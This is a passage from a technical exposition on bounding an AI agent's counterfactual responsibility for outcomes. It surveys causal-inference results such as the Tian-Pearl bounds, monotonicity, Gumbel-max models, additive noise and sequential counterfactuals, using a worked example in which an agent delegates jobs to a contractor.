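*Learning Probabilities of Causation from Finite Population Data* (2022) addresses the problem of small groups by training a model to predict the bounds. The model learned from 423 subpopulations and predicted bounds for 32,768. In a random sample of 200, the predicted bounds were close to the true ones. A learned model can thus estimate a range for a group it has little data on, but the accuracy of that range depends on how well the model generalises.

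Variables that the action does affect can sometimes lower the upper bound. In another example from Mueller and colleagues, a drug influences recovery only by causing or preventing inflammation. Ten percent of patients have inflammation with the drug and ten percent without it, and half of all patients recover in either case. Based on the recovery rates alone, the drug could be decisive for up to half the patients. But it can be decisive only for patients whose inflammation it changes, who make up at most 20 percent. Only half of those would recover with the drug, so it is decisive for at most 10 percent of all patients.

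An agent may have one data set that breaks down failures by client and another that breaks them down by job size, but none that records both. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) shows how to combine such partial information in a single optimisation problem.

### What logged choices add

A log of ordinary decisions can narrow the range further when someone made those decisions with knowledge of the jobs. Let P(F = 1) be the failure rate in the log. Four observations connect the log to the coupling:

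- A job that would fail under both actions fails in the log, whichever action the chooser took. So t is at most P(F = 1), and expected responsibility is at least p_a − P(F = 1).
- A job that would succeed under both actions succeeds in the log. It follows that expected responsibility is at least P(F = 1) − p_b.
- A job that would fail only under a must appear in the log as a delegated failure or a kept success. Expected responsibility is therefore at most P(A = a, F = 1) + P(A = b, F = 0).
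- A job that would fail only under b must appear as a delegated success or a kept failure. This makes expected responsibility at most p_a − p_b + P(A = a, F = 0) + P(A = b, F = 1).

Together with the limits from the failure rates, these are the sharp bounds that Tian and Pearl derive for combined experimental and observational data.

The agent in the earlier example keeps the password jobs and delegates everything else. Its log shows failures on 10 percent of all jobs, namely those with a corrupted file. By the first observation, expected responsibility is at least 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Together, the log and the trial give a range of 0.2 to 0.3, with the original table's value at the lower end.

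A dispatcher who always chooses an action that succeeds narrows the range to a single value. Suppose the dispatcher delegates half the jobs, keeps the other half, and never has a failure, although under random assignment 0.3 of delegated jobs and 0.2 of kept jobs fail. The dispatcher found a successful action for every job, so no job fails under both actions. Therefore t is zero, and expected but-for responsibility is exactly 0.3. The split need not be even, as long as the dispatcher keeps every job the contractor would fail (30 percent) and delegates every job the agent would fail (20 percent).

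If the dispatcher had chosen actions by coin flip, the log would have added nothing to the trial. Shu and Li (2026) point out in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* that observational data help only when the choice of action depends on how the case would respond. This dependence is confounding, which also makes a log a misleading source of failure rates. An agent therefore needs the trial to learn the rates and the confounded log to learn about the coupling.

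The log and the trial must also cover the same population of jobs. If they do, delegated failures should make up no more than a share p_a of all logged jobs. A larger share means that the log and the trial cover different jobs, or that something changed between them.

Tian and Pearl apply their bounds to an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 1.6 percent of patients given the drug died, compared with 1.4 percent of those not given it. Outside the trial, half the patients chose to take the drug. Of these, 0.2 percent died, compared with 2.8 percent of those who chose not to. The trial alone shows only that the probability of necessity is at least 0.125, so the manufacturer seems to have a good defence.

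The combined data show that the drug killed every user who died, so the probability of necessity is exactly 1. People who avoided the drug and died make up 1.4 percent of the population, the same share that would die if nobody took it. Everyone who would die without the drug is therefore among those who avoided it, so the users who died would have lived without it. Yet P(F_a = 1, F_b = 0) for the whole population could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.016. The numbers are contrived, as Tian and Pearl say, but they show that data can determine responsibility for past cases without determining expected responsibility.

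Logged choices can also change which of two actions looks worse. Mueller and colleagues consider a scarce vaccine that, in a trial, raises survival from 37 to 57 percent among people over sixty and from 45 to 55 percent among younger people. Here F is death, a is withholding the vaccine, and b is giving it. Expected but-for responsibility for withholding it is between 0.20 and 0.57 for an older person and between 0.10 and 0.55 for a younger one. Data on who chooses to get vaccinated and who survives might narrow these ranges to 0.20 to 0.40 for the older person and 0.40 to 0.55 for the younger one. Withholding the vaccine from the younger person would then carry at least as much expected responsibility, although the average benefit in the trial is larger for older people.

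### Listing every response type

A more general method, based on response types, handles all these situations. A response type lists the result a case would have under each available action. With two actions and two results, there are four types: jobs that fail under both actions, only under a, only under b, or under neither. However complicated the noise is, the coupling depends only on the probabilities of these types.

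For delegation, the agent has four unknowns, the probabilities of the four types, which must be non-negative and sum to 1. The first two must sum to 0.3, and the first and third must sum to 0.2. The second is expected but-for responsibility, and the agent can find its smallest and largest possible values with standard linear programming software. Adding a log splits each type by what the chooser did, giving eight unknown probabilities.

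*Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013) applies the method to an invented liability case. A firm mails samples of an antacid to a random tenth of households. The data imply that taking the antacid reduces the average risk of an ulcer by at least 15 percentage points, so interventional blameworthiness for giving it to everyone would be zero. But one recipient who took the antacid and developed an ulcer sues the firm.

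Among people who were sent no sample, 32 percent did not take the antacid and stayed free of ulcers. Among people who were sent one, 67 percent did not take it and developed an ulcer. Since the mailing was random, both percentages apply to the whole population. Nobody can belong to both of these groups, because people in the first would escape an ulcer without the antacid and people in the second would not, so together the groups make up 99 percent of the population.

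People who would take the antacid if sent a sample, and would get an ulcer with or without it, belong to neither group, so they make up at most 1 percent. Of those who received a sample, 14 percent took the antacid and developed an ulcer. At most one in fourteen of the people in that 14 percent, or 7 percent, would have had an ulcer anyway. The probability of necessity is therefore at least 93 percent, even though the product is beneficial on average.

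The definition of responsibility matters more when the agent has more options. Suppose the agent could also use a second contractor, who fails 10 percent of jobs. The probability that the first contractor would fail a job that both the agent and the second contractor would complete is between 0 and 0.3. If the definition requires only that at least one of them would complete the job, the probability is between 0.2 and 0.3, because all three would fail the same job at most 10 percent of the time.

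With n actions and n possible results, there are n^n response types, and including the logged action multiplies this by n, giving 81 unknowns for n = 3 and 100 billion for n = 10. Where formulas for the bounds exist, the calculation is unnecessary. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) replaced earlier step-by-step bounds, which were not tight, with direct formulas for any number of values. Shu and Li then proved that such formulas are tight in every dimension. Their proof shows that the calculation only has to track which of the results in question would occur. For a question about two of ten actions, this reduces the 100 billion unknowns to 40.

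*Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) extends the approach to any causal diagram whose observed variables take finitely many values. It proves that a finite list of noise values can reproduce every counterfactual distribution the diagram allows. If the diagram contains several independent sources of noise, their probabilities multiply, so the problem becomes polynomial instead of linear, and solving it can take exponential time.

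Balke and Pearl warn that in nonlinear problems, a search for the bounds may stop at a local maximum or minimum. The reported range is then too narrow, and an agent could conclude that its expected responsibility is within its limit when it is not.

Zhang and colleagues approximate the bounds with less computation by putting a prior on the possible models, sampling from the models that fit the data, and reporting the extremes. The middle of the sample still depends on the prior, but the extremes converge to the sharp bounds as data accumulate, provided the prior does not exclude any possible value. In a test with 1,000 simulated observations and no experiment, the method recovered the known range for the probability of necessity and sufficiency, 0 to 0.6775. The true value was 0.1867, so even a correct range can do little to narrow down the answer.

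The problem is larger for an agent that moves between states. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) count one response type for every way of assigning a next state to each state-action pair. With ten states and two actions, a single step has 10^20 types. They avoid enumerating these types by deriving direct formulas for the bounds. They also add assumptions, because the bounds without them are often uninformative and become more so over a sequence of decisions. Their *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) widens the bounds to allow for sampling error in the learned transition probabilities.

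All these methods assume that each case has a response type, meaning a definite result under every action. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) traces this to Pearl's assumption that a deterministic model underlies the probabilities. Tian and Pearl make an exception for quantum mechanics, where randomness is intrinsic. If a contractor's failures were also intrinsically random, there might be no fact about whether the contractor would have failed at a job the agent completed, and so no true coupling for the bounds to enclose.

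### Bounds on graded measures

A trial also bounds expected harm when outcomes come in degrees. For two actions a and b, the coupling that pairs the worst outcomes under a with the worst under b gives the smallest expected harm, and the coupling that pairs the worst under a with the best under b gives the largest.

Suppose delegating a job loses the owner 0 or 10 units with equal probability, and the agent's own work loses 2 or 4, also with equal probability. If the jobs that go badly when delegated would also go badly when the agent does them, delegation saves 2 units on half the jobs and loses an extra 6 on the other half, so expected harm is 3. If those jobs would instead go well when the agent does them, delegation saves 4 or loses an extra 8, so expected harm is 4. Both values exceed the difference between the average losses, which is 2. With graded outcomes, a trial can therefore prove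 that expected harm is larger than the difference in averages.

An agent can also use the response-type method to look for the largest and smallest values of Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, because this degree is a weighted sum of the probabilities of fully described cases. Suzy's range of 1/2 to 3/4 is a small example. The model must include every variable that affects the degree, such as which rock hits first, and each added variable multiplies the number of response types.

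For outcomes on a continuous scale, *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) gives sharp bounds on a probability of necessity with two thresholds. Suppose delegated jobs lose at least 10 units with probability 0.2, and jobs the agent keeps lose at least 5 units with probability 0.1. If a randomly delegated job lost at least 10 units, the probability that it would have lost less than 5 had the agent kept it is between 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and 1. Such bounds are often wide in practice, according to the paper, because they allow for any dependence between the two outcomes.

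## Assumptions that turn the bounds into a single number

If an agent's limit on expected responsibility is 0.15 and the data allow anything from 0.1 to 0.3, the agent cannot tell from the bounds whether it may delegate. It can add an assumption about the coupling, which is how outcomes under different actions pair up. Each assumption below selects one of the couplings the data allow, or at least rules some out.

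### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is the assumption that action a never prevents a bad outcome that b would have produced. In the delegation case, it means the contractor would fail every job the agent would fail.

As before, jobs that fail under both actions cancel, so

p_a − p_b = P(F_a = 1, F_b = 0) − P(F_a = 0, F_b = 1)

Monotonicity sets the last term to zero. Expected but-for responsibility for delegating is then 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the probability of necessity is 0.1/0.3, or one third. The responsibility of 0.1 is the lower end of its range and equals interventional blameworthiness.

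*Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) illustrates monotonicity with smoking, which presumably never protects anyone from lung cancer. For delegation, the assumption would be plausible if the contractor had the same skills and tools as the agent but fewer permissions. It fails when the contractor has something useful that the agent lacks. In the original table of job kinds, delegation rescues 10 percent of jobs because the contractor has a software licence. By the equation above, the resulting error equals the share of jobs that delegation rescues, so assuming monotonicity gives 0.1 when the correct value is 0.2.

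Data can refute monotonicity. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) notes that monotonicity implies an inequality within every group of cases with the same recorded characteristics. For delegation, the failure rate under a must be at least as high as under b in each group. The overall rates of 0.3 and 0.2 satisfy this inequality, but the outside jobs in the earlier example with two sources of work violate it. They failed 10 percent of the time when delegated and 30 percent when the agent did them. Delegation must therefore have prevented failure in at least 20 percent of them, which monotonicity rules out.

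The assumption could be false even if every group passed the test, because each group could still contain a few rescued jobs and a larger number of harmed ones.

A log of ordinary decisions can also test monotonicity. If monotonicity holds, every job that would fail under b fails whoever does it, and every job that would succeed under a succeeds whoever does it, so the failure rate in any log of the same population of jobs must lie between 0.2 and 0.3. The agent that recognises and keeps the password jobs has a log with a failure rate of 0.1, which refutes monotonicity even if nobody recorded where the jobs came from.

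*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) uses a more flexible definition, in which the direction of the effect depends on which action has the higher rate. Applied to each group separately, it gives 0.4 for in-house jobs, where delegation only harms, and 0 for outside jobs, where delegation only rescues, for an average of 0.2. Splitting the groups further can raise this figure but never lower it, so an agent that records few details about its jobs will tend to report low responsibility.

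With more than two possible results, assuming that an action can change the result in only one direction is not enough to give a single number. Suppose a job can succeed, finish late or fail, and delegation never improves the result. Six pairs of results with and without delegation remain possible. The trial gives two independent probabilities for each action, and the probabilities of the six pairs must add up to 1, so there are five equations for six unknowns. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* therefore adopts a stronger assumption for ordered outcomes. If delegation could worsen a result by at most one level, for example, only five pairs would remain and the equations would have a single solution.

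### Independent failures

*Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* also considers an alternative to monotonicity, namely that F_a and F_b are independent among cases with the same recorded characteristics. Expected but-for responsibility in each group is then p_a × (1 − p_b). Neither assumption implies the other, and they can give quite different answers:

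| Assumption | All jobs together | In-house and outside jobs separately, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, with the direction set by the failure rates | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Independence | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Independence is plausible if the records include everything that makes a job hard for both agents, so that the remaining failures come from unrelated slips. An unrecorded corrupted file violates this assumption because it makes both agents fail together. In the original table, both would fail on 10 percent of jobs, but assuming independence gives 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent. The assumption therefore overstates the agent's responsibility, and in this example recording the source of each job makes the error larger.

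Any two failure rates are compatible with independence, so the rates alone cannot rule it out, but a log sometimes can. Jobs that both agents would fail must also fail in the log, so a logged failure rate below 6 percent would rule out independence across all jobs.

### Two forms of monotonicity for prediction sets

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies a limit on harm much like a limit on expected responsibility. To help a person label images, a classifier narrows the possible labels to a shorter list, called a prediction set, and the person must choose from it. This can raise average accuracy, but it harms a person who would have been right alone and is wrong with the list. If a is using the system, b is working alone and F = 1 means the label is wrong, the average harm is P(F_a = 1,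 F_b = 0).

The stronger assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, concerns two lists that both contain the right label, where one list is part of the other. Anyone who would find the right label in the longer list would also find it in the shorter one. Working alone amounts to using the full list. A person who is right alone therefore stays right if the short list includes the right label, and is certain to be wrong if it does not. The harm is simply

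P(right alone, and the list omits the right label)

Researchers can estimate this without deploying the system, using data on people working alone and the lists the classifier would have shown them. But no experiment can verify the assumption, because it compares two attempts by the same person at the same image with everything else unchanged. The assumption would fail for someone who recognises the right label partly because a similar but clearly worse option appears beside it.

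The weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, is only that the probability of success is at least as high with the shorter list. Experimenters can test it by giving people different lists, but it only bounds the harm. The lower bound is the same expression as before. The upper bound adds the cases in which the list contains the right label but the person would be wrong alone. It adds them because, when the list contains the right label, people fail no more often with the list than alone, but all the people who fail with the list might have been right alone.

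Suppose people working alone are right in 770 of 1,000 cases, and the list omits the right label in 20 of those 770. The list includes the right label in 200 of the other 230 cases. Harm is 2 percent under the stronger assumption, but between 2 and 22 percent under the weaker one. Straitouri and colleagues report that the gap was often large in their own tests too.

Their method adjusts the length of the lists to keep expected harm below a chosen limit. Under the stronger assumption, with a limit of 1 percent and 999 calibration cases, it accepts a setting only if at most 9 of those cases are harmful. They tested it on two sets of labels. The first came from people working alone and excluded the noisiest images because people did poorly on them. The second had 194,407 labels from 2,751 people using the lists. Every setting that shortened the lists caused some harm, and the most accurate settings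 exceeded a limit of 1 percent. The main experiments calculated harm under the stronger assumption, so they are evidence that the calibration works but not that the assumption is true.

### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model

Learned world models often predict which of many states will come next, and these states may have no natural order from better to worse. Oberst and Sontag propose an assumption for this setting called counterfactual stability. Under this assumption, if outcome i occurred under a, the outcome under b could have been a different outcome j only if switching to b multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of i.

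They motivate it with an example in which there are four outcomes:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under a | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under b | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Factor | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 2.5 |

A simulator can reproduce these probabilities by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and giving each outcome its own interval. Suppose outcome 2 occurred under a, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. The same number produces outcome 3 under b if the intervals follow the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but outcome 4 if they follow the order 1, 2, 4, 3. Outcome 3 is an odd answer, and stability rules it out, because b makes outcome 3 less likely while leaving outcome 2 as likely as before.

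Stability alone does not generally determine the coupling when there are more than two outcomes. Oberst and Sontag therefore use a specific model that satisfies it, the Gumbel-max model. For each outcome j, the model draws an independent noise value g_j = −log(−log u_j), where u_j is uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome that occurs is the one with the largest value of

log p_j + g_j

This reproduces any set of probabilities p_j. To answer a counterfactual question, the agent infers which noise values are compatible with what happened. It then replaces each p_j with p'_j, the probability under b, and finds the largest value again.

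The proof of stability is short. If i occurred under a and j would have occurred under b, then

log p_i + g_i > log p_j + g_j
log p'_i + g_i < log p'_j + g_j

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the noise and leaves p'_i / p_i < p'_j / p_j, which is the condition that stability requires.

With two outcomes, stability reduces to monotonicity. Switching from delegation to the agent's own work multiplies the probability of success by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and the probability of failure by 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. A delegated job that succeeded would therefore also have succeeded in the agent's hands. The probability that a job succeeds under a and fails under b is zero, and expected but-for responsibility is 0.1. The same holds for any two failure rates with p_a ≥ p_b, because then

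(1 − p_b) / (1 − p_a) ≥ 1 ≥ p_b / p_a

If p_b is larger, delegation only prevents failures, so the responsibility is zero. Either way, a Gumbel-max model of success and failure gives max(0, p_a − p_b), the lowest responsibility that the failure rates allow. An agent that adopts the model as a neutral technical default is therefore using the estimate most favorable to itself.

The answer also depends on how finely the model divides up the outcomes. Suppose delegated jobs finish on time with probability 0.5, finish late with probability 0.2 and fail with probability 0.3, while the agent's own probabilities are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The factor for lateness is 0.5, lower than the factor of 0.67 for failure, so some jobs that were late when delegated might have failed in the agent's hands. Under the Gumbel-max model, the probability that a job fails under both actions is

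1 / (1 + 0.7/0.2 + 0.2/0.3) = 0.194

Expected responsibility for failure is then 0.3 − 0.194, or about 0.106. It was 0.1 when the model treated late and punctual jobs as one outcome, although the failure rates are the same.

Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot distinguish the Gumbel-max model from another mechanism with the same outcome probabilities. But recording more about each case can refute the model. With two outcomes, stability fails whenever monotonicity fails, and monotonicity fails when the outside jobs do better under delegation.

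Stability also permits some strange results. In an example from Lally and colleagues, a system moved from state 0 to state 1, although it could equally have moved to state 2. From a different starting point, it reaches state 2 with probability 0.6 and state 0 with probability 0.4. Given the observed move, the Gumbel-max model raises the counterfactual probability of state 2 from that starting point to 0.65. Lally and colleagues argue that an outcome that was possible but did not happen should not become more likely in the counterfactual. They add this as a condition, and also require that an observed outcome not become less likely. The data alone allow any counterfactual probability of state 2 from 0 to 1, while stability and the two added conditions together give exactly 0.6.

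Without stability, the added conditions are a fairly modest assumption. For delegation, they require that the agent be at least as likely to fail at a job the contractor failed as at an average job. The probability that both would fail is then at least 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and expected responsibility lies between 0.1 and 0.24. An agent with a limit of 0.25 on expected responsibility could therefore delegate without assuming that the contractor never succeeds at a job the agent would have failed.

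A counterfactual model also inherits any errors in the outcome probabilities. Oberst and Sontag showed this with simulated sepsis patients, where discharge scored 1 and death −1. They learned a world model from 1,000 patient records that left out glucose levels and diabetes, and used it to find a new treatment policy. Over 100 repetitions, the existing policy scored 0.31 on average. The learned model predicted 0.81 for the new policy, but the policy actually scored −0.27.

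In the main run, the Gumbel-max counterfactuals were similarly optimistic. They implied that about 10 percent of the patients had died but would most likely have lived under the new policy. Treating this as a finding of responsibility would wrongly blame the existing policy for those deaths. The counterfactuals still helped find the fault. In one of these cases, the patient's full record showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low.

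### Additive noise and invertible mechanisms

For outcomes on a continuous scale, a common assumption is additive noise:

outcome = g(state, action) + U

One assumption is that the noise U is the same under every action. Suppose delegated jobs take 5 hours on average and the agent's own jobs take 3. If a delegated job took 7 hours, U was +2, so the agent would have needed 5 hours to do it itself. The assumption identifies the counterfactual because changing the action shifts the result by the same amount in every case.

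Additive noise is plausible when the unobserved influences add to the result without changing how much the choice of action matters, such as a delay in receiving the files that holds up either agent equally. Data can refute this assumption, because it requires the outcomes under a to have the same distribution as those under b, apart from a shift. In the earlier example where delegation lost 0 or 10 units and the agent's own work lost 2 or 4, the spreads are 10 and 2, so the noise cannot be additive. Equal spreads do not confirm the assumption, because the two distributions can have the same shape even if the jobs that take longest when delegated are the quickest for the agent.

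If failure means exceeding a threshold, such as taking more than 8 hours, additive noise implies monotonicity. Suppose delegation adds 2 hours to every job. Any job that exceeds the threshold when the agent does it also exceeds it when delegated, so the assumption again gives the lowest expected responsibility. For other kinds of failure, additive noise may not imply monotonicity. Suppose a boat on heading a ends up anywhere between 0 and 10 metres along a shore, with equal probability, and on heading b it ends up exactly 3 metres further along. A reef lies between 4 and 6 metres. The boat hits it with probability 0.2 on either heading, so interventional blameworthiness is zero. But whenever the boat hits the reef on heading a, it would have missed it on heading b, so expected but-for responsibility is 0.2, the highest value the two rates allow.

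*Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) studies a broader class, in which the outcome is an invertible function of the noise for each state and action. This class includes models with additive noise and models in which the action also stretches or compresses the noise. Invertibility alone is not enough to give a single number, because the noise can still be relabeled separately for each action, for example by replacing U with 1 − U under one of them.

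Their simplest theorem therefore adds two conditions. The noise must be independent of the state and the action, and the outcome must always rise with the noise or always fall with it. Each case then keeps the same rank when the action changes. Suppose job times are normally distributed, with a mean of 5 hours and a standard deviation of 2 for delegated jobs, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for the agent's own. A delegated job that took 9 hours was two standard deviations above average, so the agent would have taken 5 hours, which is two standard deviations above its own average. Pairing outcomes by rank gives the smallest expected harm that the two distributions allow, because the worst cases under one action are also the worst under the other.

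Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues also cover logs in which hidden factors influence the choice of action. One of their theorems uses an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the action and is independent of the noise. For example, the instrument could be a coin flip that encourages the agent to delegate but doesn't force it to. The instrument must take at least as many values as there are actions and strongly affect the choice. The theorem removes the need for a randomised trial, but it still relies on an assumption about the coupling, that the outcome rises or falls steadily with the noise.

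An outcome with several dimensions, such as a position on a map, has no single direction in which it rises. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend the simplest theorem to such outcomes. Another of their theorems covers several dimensions, but it requires recorded variables that account for all the dependence between the noise and the action, along with further technical conditions.

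*Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) states the general requirement for learned invertible models, that all models that fit the data must recover the same noise, up to a relabelling that does not depend on the action. This suggests training several models and comparing their counterfactuals as a partial check. If two models fit equally well but disagree about what would have happened, the assumptions built into them are not enough. Agreement is weaker evidence, because similar training procedures may favour the same arbitrary coupling.

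### Correcting a prediction with the observed outcome

Having proved that a world model's predictions do not determine counterfactuals, *Counterfactual World Models* looks for physical reasons to accept something close to additive noise. It calculates the counterfactual outcome as

observed outcome under a + predicted outcome under b − predicted outcome under a

Suppose the model predicts that a boat will travel 10 metres north on one heading and 10 metres east on another. The boat takes the northern heading and ends up 2 metres west of the predicted point because of an unseen current. The formula assumes the same drift on the other heading, so it estimates that the boat would have ended up 8 metres east of its starting point. This residual correction needs no additional training. When the model's predictions are accurate, the correction is exact in every world with additive noise, and no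 other rule based on the same information is.

The physical assumption is that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. The propeller pushes the boat, and so does the current. Each can alter the effect of the other only by first moving the boat somewhere else, for example into a part of the river where the current is stronger. Over a short time this indirect effect is small. If h is the duration and C is a constant that limits the terms beyond the first-order forces, the average squared error with exact predictions is at most

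4C²h⁴

The variance due to the disturbance shrinks only in proportion to h², provided different disturbances have distinguishable effects. The fraction of that variance left unexplained by the correction therefore shrinks as h², so halving a short duration cuts the fraction to about a quarter of its previous value. The paper proves that no method using unpaired data and one observed outcome can guarantee a faster rate. Errors in the learned predictions add to the total, except for errors shared by both actions, which cancel.

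Simulators allow a direct check of the result because they can replay the same disturbance with a different action. The experiments used images of a robot hand, a ball-in-cup game, a reaching robot arm and a container of liquid. The score was R², the share of the variation in the true counterfactual that a method explains.

| Method | Counterfactual R² on the four simulators |
|---|---|
| Learned world model alone | 38–46% |
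| True simulator, without seeing the outcome | 49–51% |
| Learned world model with residual correction | 86–96% |

The corrected model did better than the true simulator because the observed outcome carries information about the disturbance. When the experimenters swapped in outcomes from other disturbances, R² fell to between −15 and 6 percent. On a fifth simulator, of an underwater vehicle, R² was 71–74 percent with the standard 8,000 episodes and 90–94 percent with sixteen times as many. In the main results, the correction operated on physical quantities such as joint angles, which a separate model estimated from the image features. Training that model required labelled examples.

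The correction fails when a disturbance scales the command instead of adding a force. Suppose motors deliver the full command on average, but a worn one delivers 80 percent. A command of 10 moves the arm 8 units. A command of −10 would have moved it −8, but the formula gives 8 − 10 − 10 = −12. A prediction of −10, which ignores the observed outcome, would have been closer. In the robot-hand experiment with this kind of fault, R² was at most 11 percent with the correction and 41–42 percent without it.

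Contacts cause a similar failure, because a small change in force can determine whether a robot touches a block. For the velocities of a pushed block, the correction scored between −44 and 6 percent even when the simulator supplied exact average predictions, while ignoring the outcome scored between 20 and 39 percent.

Ordinary data can reveal some of these problems. For example, a scaling fault makes outcomes vary more under larger commands. But ordinary data cannot show that the interaction between action and disturbance is small. Showing this requires a simulator, knowledge of where the disturbance enters the system, or paired trials in which the disturbance lasts long enough to try both actions.

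Residual correction is therefore best suited to questions such as whether a drone on another course would have missed a wall in the same gust. It does not suit yes-or-no results, such as whether a delegated job succeeded. For a job that failed under delegation, the formula gives 1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 as the probability that it would also have failed if the agent had done it. The probability of necessity would then be 0.1, but the failure rates imply that it is at least one third. For a job that succeeded under delegation, the formula gives a failure probability of −0.1.

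### Starting from a causal graph

All the assumptions so far restrict how noise affects the outcome. Another approach is to assume only a causal graph and check whether the graph and the data determine the answer. The graph shows which variables directly affect which others, and which share unobserved causes. Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022) take this approach in *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, using neural causal models, which are structural causal models whose equations are neural networks.

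Xia and colleagues' algorithm trains two networks that are both consistent with the graph and fit the available data. One minimises the answer to the counterfactual question, and the other maximises it. If the two answers match, the algorithm returns that value. Otherwise it reports failure. They prove that, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the algorithm returns a value exactly when the graph and the data identify the answer, and that the value is correct.

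The graph is informative mainly because of the links it leaves out. In one example, a casino has three slot machines, and a data scientist suspects that it predicts each customer's choice from their mood and adjusts the payouts. In her model, every machine wins 40 percent of the time overall, but customers who chose machine 2 would have won 60 percent of the time on machine 0. If the choice and the payout in fact have no common cause, those customers would have won on machine 0 at the ordinary rate of 40 percent. Her model then satisfies every constraint that the true graph places on experiments but violates one that it places on counterfactuals. To leave the hidden link out of the graph, whoever draws it has to know that the choice and the payout have no common cause.

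Even the correct graph does not determine the coupling for delegation, because both tables of job kinds have the same graph. Ideally, the two networks would return 0.1 and 0.3, and the algorithm would report failure. This is an advantage over a single trained model, which would return some number between those two without warning.

Xia and colleagues tested the method on 32 combinations of question, graph and data. One version used generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce samples that another cannot tell from real data. It was usually right about whether the answer was identified, and when the answer was identified, its error was consistently below 0.05 with enough data. A version trained by maximum likelihood did much worse on questions with no unique answer, possibly because it tends to treat every question as identified. The tests covered four types of question,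 but not the probability that an action makes the difference between failure and success.

In practice, the algorithm has to decide whether two answers are equal using imperfectly trained networks. If the search for the extremes stops too early, the answers may look equal when they are not, and the agent receives a single number that neither the graph nor the data support.

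## Many steps and other agents between the action and the outcome

In the delegation example, one action leads directly to one result, so a single coupling is enough. But most agents act in sequences. A job may have several stages, the agent may choose again after each one, and the contractor reacts to what the agent does. To find out whether a failed job would have succeeded if the agent had acted differently, the agent has to trace an alternative course of events from the decision to the end. At every stage, it needs to know how the actual result is coupled with the result of another action, possibly in another state. It needs the same information about every random choice by another agent, and about its own later choices if they are random.

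### Counterfactuals along an observed path

A Markov decision process is a standard model of sequential choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, rewards, and a probability P(s' | s, a) of moving to state s' after action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A learned world model supplies these transition probabilities.

Lally and colleagues turn such a process into a structural causal model by giving each step t its own independent noise. Abduction then works one step at a time. If the agent took action a_t in state s_t and moved to s_{t+1}, this reveals something about the noise at step t, and so about where any other action in any other state would have led at that moment. The counterfactual transition probability is

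P(s and a would have led to s' at step t | s_t and a_t led to s_{t+1})

Replacing the ordinary probabilities with these at each step produces a counterfactual Markov decision process that starts where the observed episode started. An investigator can run any alternative policy in it to estimate how that episode would have gone. Repeating the observed action in the observed state always leads to the observed next state.

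The coupling at each step is unknown, so the data give only a range. Let q be the ordinary probability of the observed transition and p the ordinary probability of the counterfactual one. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability lies between

max(0, (p − (1 − q)) / q) and min(1, p / q)

For a single delegated job that failed, q is 0.3 and p, the agent's own chance of success, is 0.8. The formula gives a range of 1/3 to 1, the same range already found for the probability of necessity.

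The range is 0 to 1 whenever p is between q and 1 − q, inclusive. This is common in random environments, where any particular transition is improbable. If the process could have moved to any of ten states with equal probability, q is 0.1, and the observation doesn't limit the counterfactual probability of any transition whose ordinary probability is between 0.1 and 0.9.

### How the range widens

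Suppose a job has two stages and succeeds only if both succeed. The contractor completes each stage with probability 0.8, and the agent with probability 0.9. The agent delegated the job, and the contractor completed the first stage but failed at the second. Would the job have succeeded if the agent had done both stages?

- At the first stage, the contractor succeeded, so q = 0.8 and p = 0.9. The agent would have succeeded with a probability between (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.875 and 1.
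- At the second stage, the contractor failed, so q = 0.2 and p = 0.9. The agent would have succeeded with a probability between (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.2 = 0.5 and 1.

Because the noise at the two stages is independent, the probabilities multiply, and the answer is between 0.4375 and 1. Each earlier stage the contractor completed multiplies the lower bound by another 0.875.

| Stages in the job (failure at the last one) | No assumptions | With the two assumptions of Lally and colleagues | Rerun with fresh randomness |
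|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.44 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.29 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.15 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.35 |

The first assumption is counterfactual stability, and the second is the two conditions that Lally and colleagues add to it. In this example, stability implies that the agent would have completed every stage the contractor completed. The early stages then contribute a factor of exactly 1, so they no longer widen the range. The second assumption lowers the upper end of the range from 1 to 0.9. The contractor could have succeeded at the last stage but did not, so success there cannot become more likely than in an ordinary forecast.

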